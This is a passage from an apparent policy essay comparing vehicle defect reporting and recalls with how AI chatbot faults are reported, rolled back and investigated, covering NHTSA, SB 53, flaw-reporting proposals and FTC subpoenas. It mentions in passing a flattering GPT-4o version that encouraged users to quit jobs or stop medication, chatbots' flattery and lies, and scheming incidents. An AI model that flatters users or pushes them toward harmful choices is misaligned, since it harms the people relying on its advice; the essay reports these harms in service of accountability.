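Even so, the senators argued that NHTSA couldn't check Tesla's claims with the data it collects. They asked it to require mileage, the number of cars in use, and reports of events without a crash, such as traffic violations and sudden stops. NHTSA had rejected much of this three weeks earlier. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism rather than a way to compare companies, and said that reports of near misses would add to the burden. It can request mileage once it has opened an investigation. This is a reasonable way to find individual defects,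 but buyers have to rely on the companies' own statistics.

The public version of the reports contains even less information, because a company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. The senators wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds such details. A judge allowed NHTSA to keep largely the same details from the Washington Post.

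Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database rely on press coverage rather than on the vendor. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that journalists favor novel, emotional stories with clear harm, so these databases will under-represent technical incidents such as scheming. This is plausible, but they assume it rather than measure it. Checking how many of their 698 incidents also appear in the databases would test it. They add that entries can take months to appear, and that even the EU's reporting deadlines of two to 15 days are too slow for emergencies in which officials need to act within hours.

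### What a recall adds

A recall is a formal correction of a defective product already sold, by repair, replacement, refund or software update. When a US carmaker decides that its cars have a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days. It must then notify owners, normally within 60 days, offer a free remedy, and report each quarter how many cars have received it. If the carmaker refuses to recall the cars, NHTSA can order it to do so after finding a defect itself. The same duties apply when the remedy is an over-the-air software update, as in Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall.

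A vendor that restores an earlier version of a chatbot has none of these duties. It can act much faster, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. The change also reaches every user once the vendor has replaced the model on its own servers, whereas a recalled car stays defective until its owner brings it in, and many owners never do. The Honda that the Ford hit in San Antonio still had not been repaired four years after a January 2020 airbag recall.

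Rolling back a model does not undo what people did because of it. Someone who quit a job or stopped taking medication in April 2025 because GPT-4o encouraged it would still face the consequences after OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI published two explanations, which reached people who follow such news. A recall-style notice would have gone to every account that had used the faulty version, with the dates and the kind of advice to reconsider. Vendors often have the records to send such notices, at least when they know which requests the fault affected.

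A recall also creates a public record that the product was defective, which other customers, courts and competitors can use. After a silent update, a customer who complained may find that the behavior has stopped and have no way to show that it happened. Honda's "product update" for sudden braking falls between the two, because the company admitted a software fault to its dealers without declaring a recall.

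A formal recall would be a slow way to fix the small faults that vendors correct every week, and the threat of one might make a company reluctant to admit a problem. A recall makes more sense for faults that could have led people to harm themselves or others. No US agency has clear power to recall a chatbot. The EU's AI Act provides for recalls, which can mean disabling a system, but most of the relevant duties for high-risk systems now don't apply until December 2027 or later.

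### Joining complaints and reports

The United States already connects the two channels for household products. Anyone can report a dangerous product on SaferProducts.gov, a website run by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission sends the report to the manufacturer within five business days where practicable, and usually publishes it ten business days later with any comments the manufacturer wants published. The manufacturer then can't easily claim it didn't know about the hazard, and customers with the same problem can see that someone else has reported it.

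Several proposals from 2025 would do something similar for AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues, focuses on flaws rather than incidents, so that people could report dangerous behavior before it hurts anyone. It proposes a standard form that helps the vendor reproduce the problem, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company the flaw may affect. Sharing reports is especially useful for language models because a trick or failure found in one often affects others, whereas a company that receives a complaint through its support desk has no reason to tell its competitors.

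The form would also have helped with Claude's faults in 2025, when Anthropic had many complaints but few that pointed to a particular answer. But most customers won't fill in a technical form, least of all someone emerging from a delusion. Longpre and colleagues mainly had in mind researchers and other outside testers, like the people at PIRG, rather than customers like the parents who bought the bear.

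In *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, Gailmard and colleagues propose that governments collect reports of harm from AI much as they do for drugs and other products, and argue that such a system could start small and grow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 adopted that structure a few months later, but it defines reportable incidents so narrowly that few users will have any to report.

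A more useful way to link complaints to mandatory reporting would be to copy NHTSA's definition of notice. If a customer's credible allegation of serious harm started the reporting deadline for a chatbot vendor, the vendor would have to read its complaints promptly and couldn't wait until it was sure of the cause. Vendors could fairly object that many allegations are false and that a campaign of complaints could overwhelm them with paperwork. Carmakers face the same problem, and their rule limits the burden by requiring a crash with specific consequences. For chatbots, the law might begin with deaths, hospital treatment and large financial losses. It would still miss flattery and most lies, which someone would have to find by searching the conversations.

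For now, the US government mostly investigates after the fact. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. With a subpoena, the FTC can obtain internal records that complaints don't contain and SB 53 doesn't require. But it has to know which company to ask and roughly what to ask for, and a subpoena covers only its recipients.
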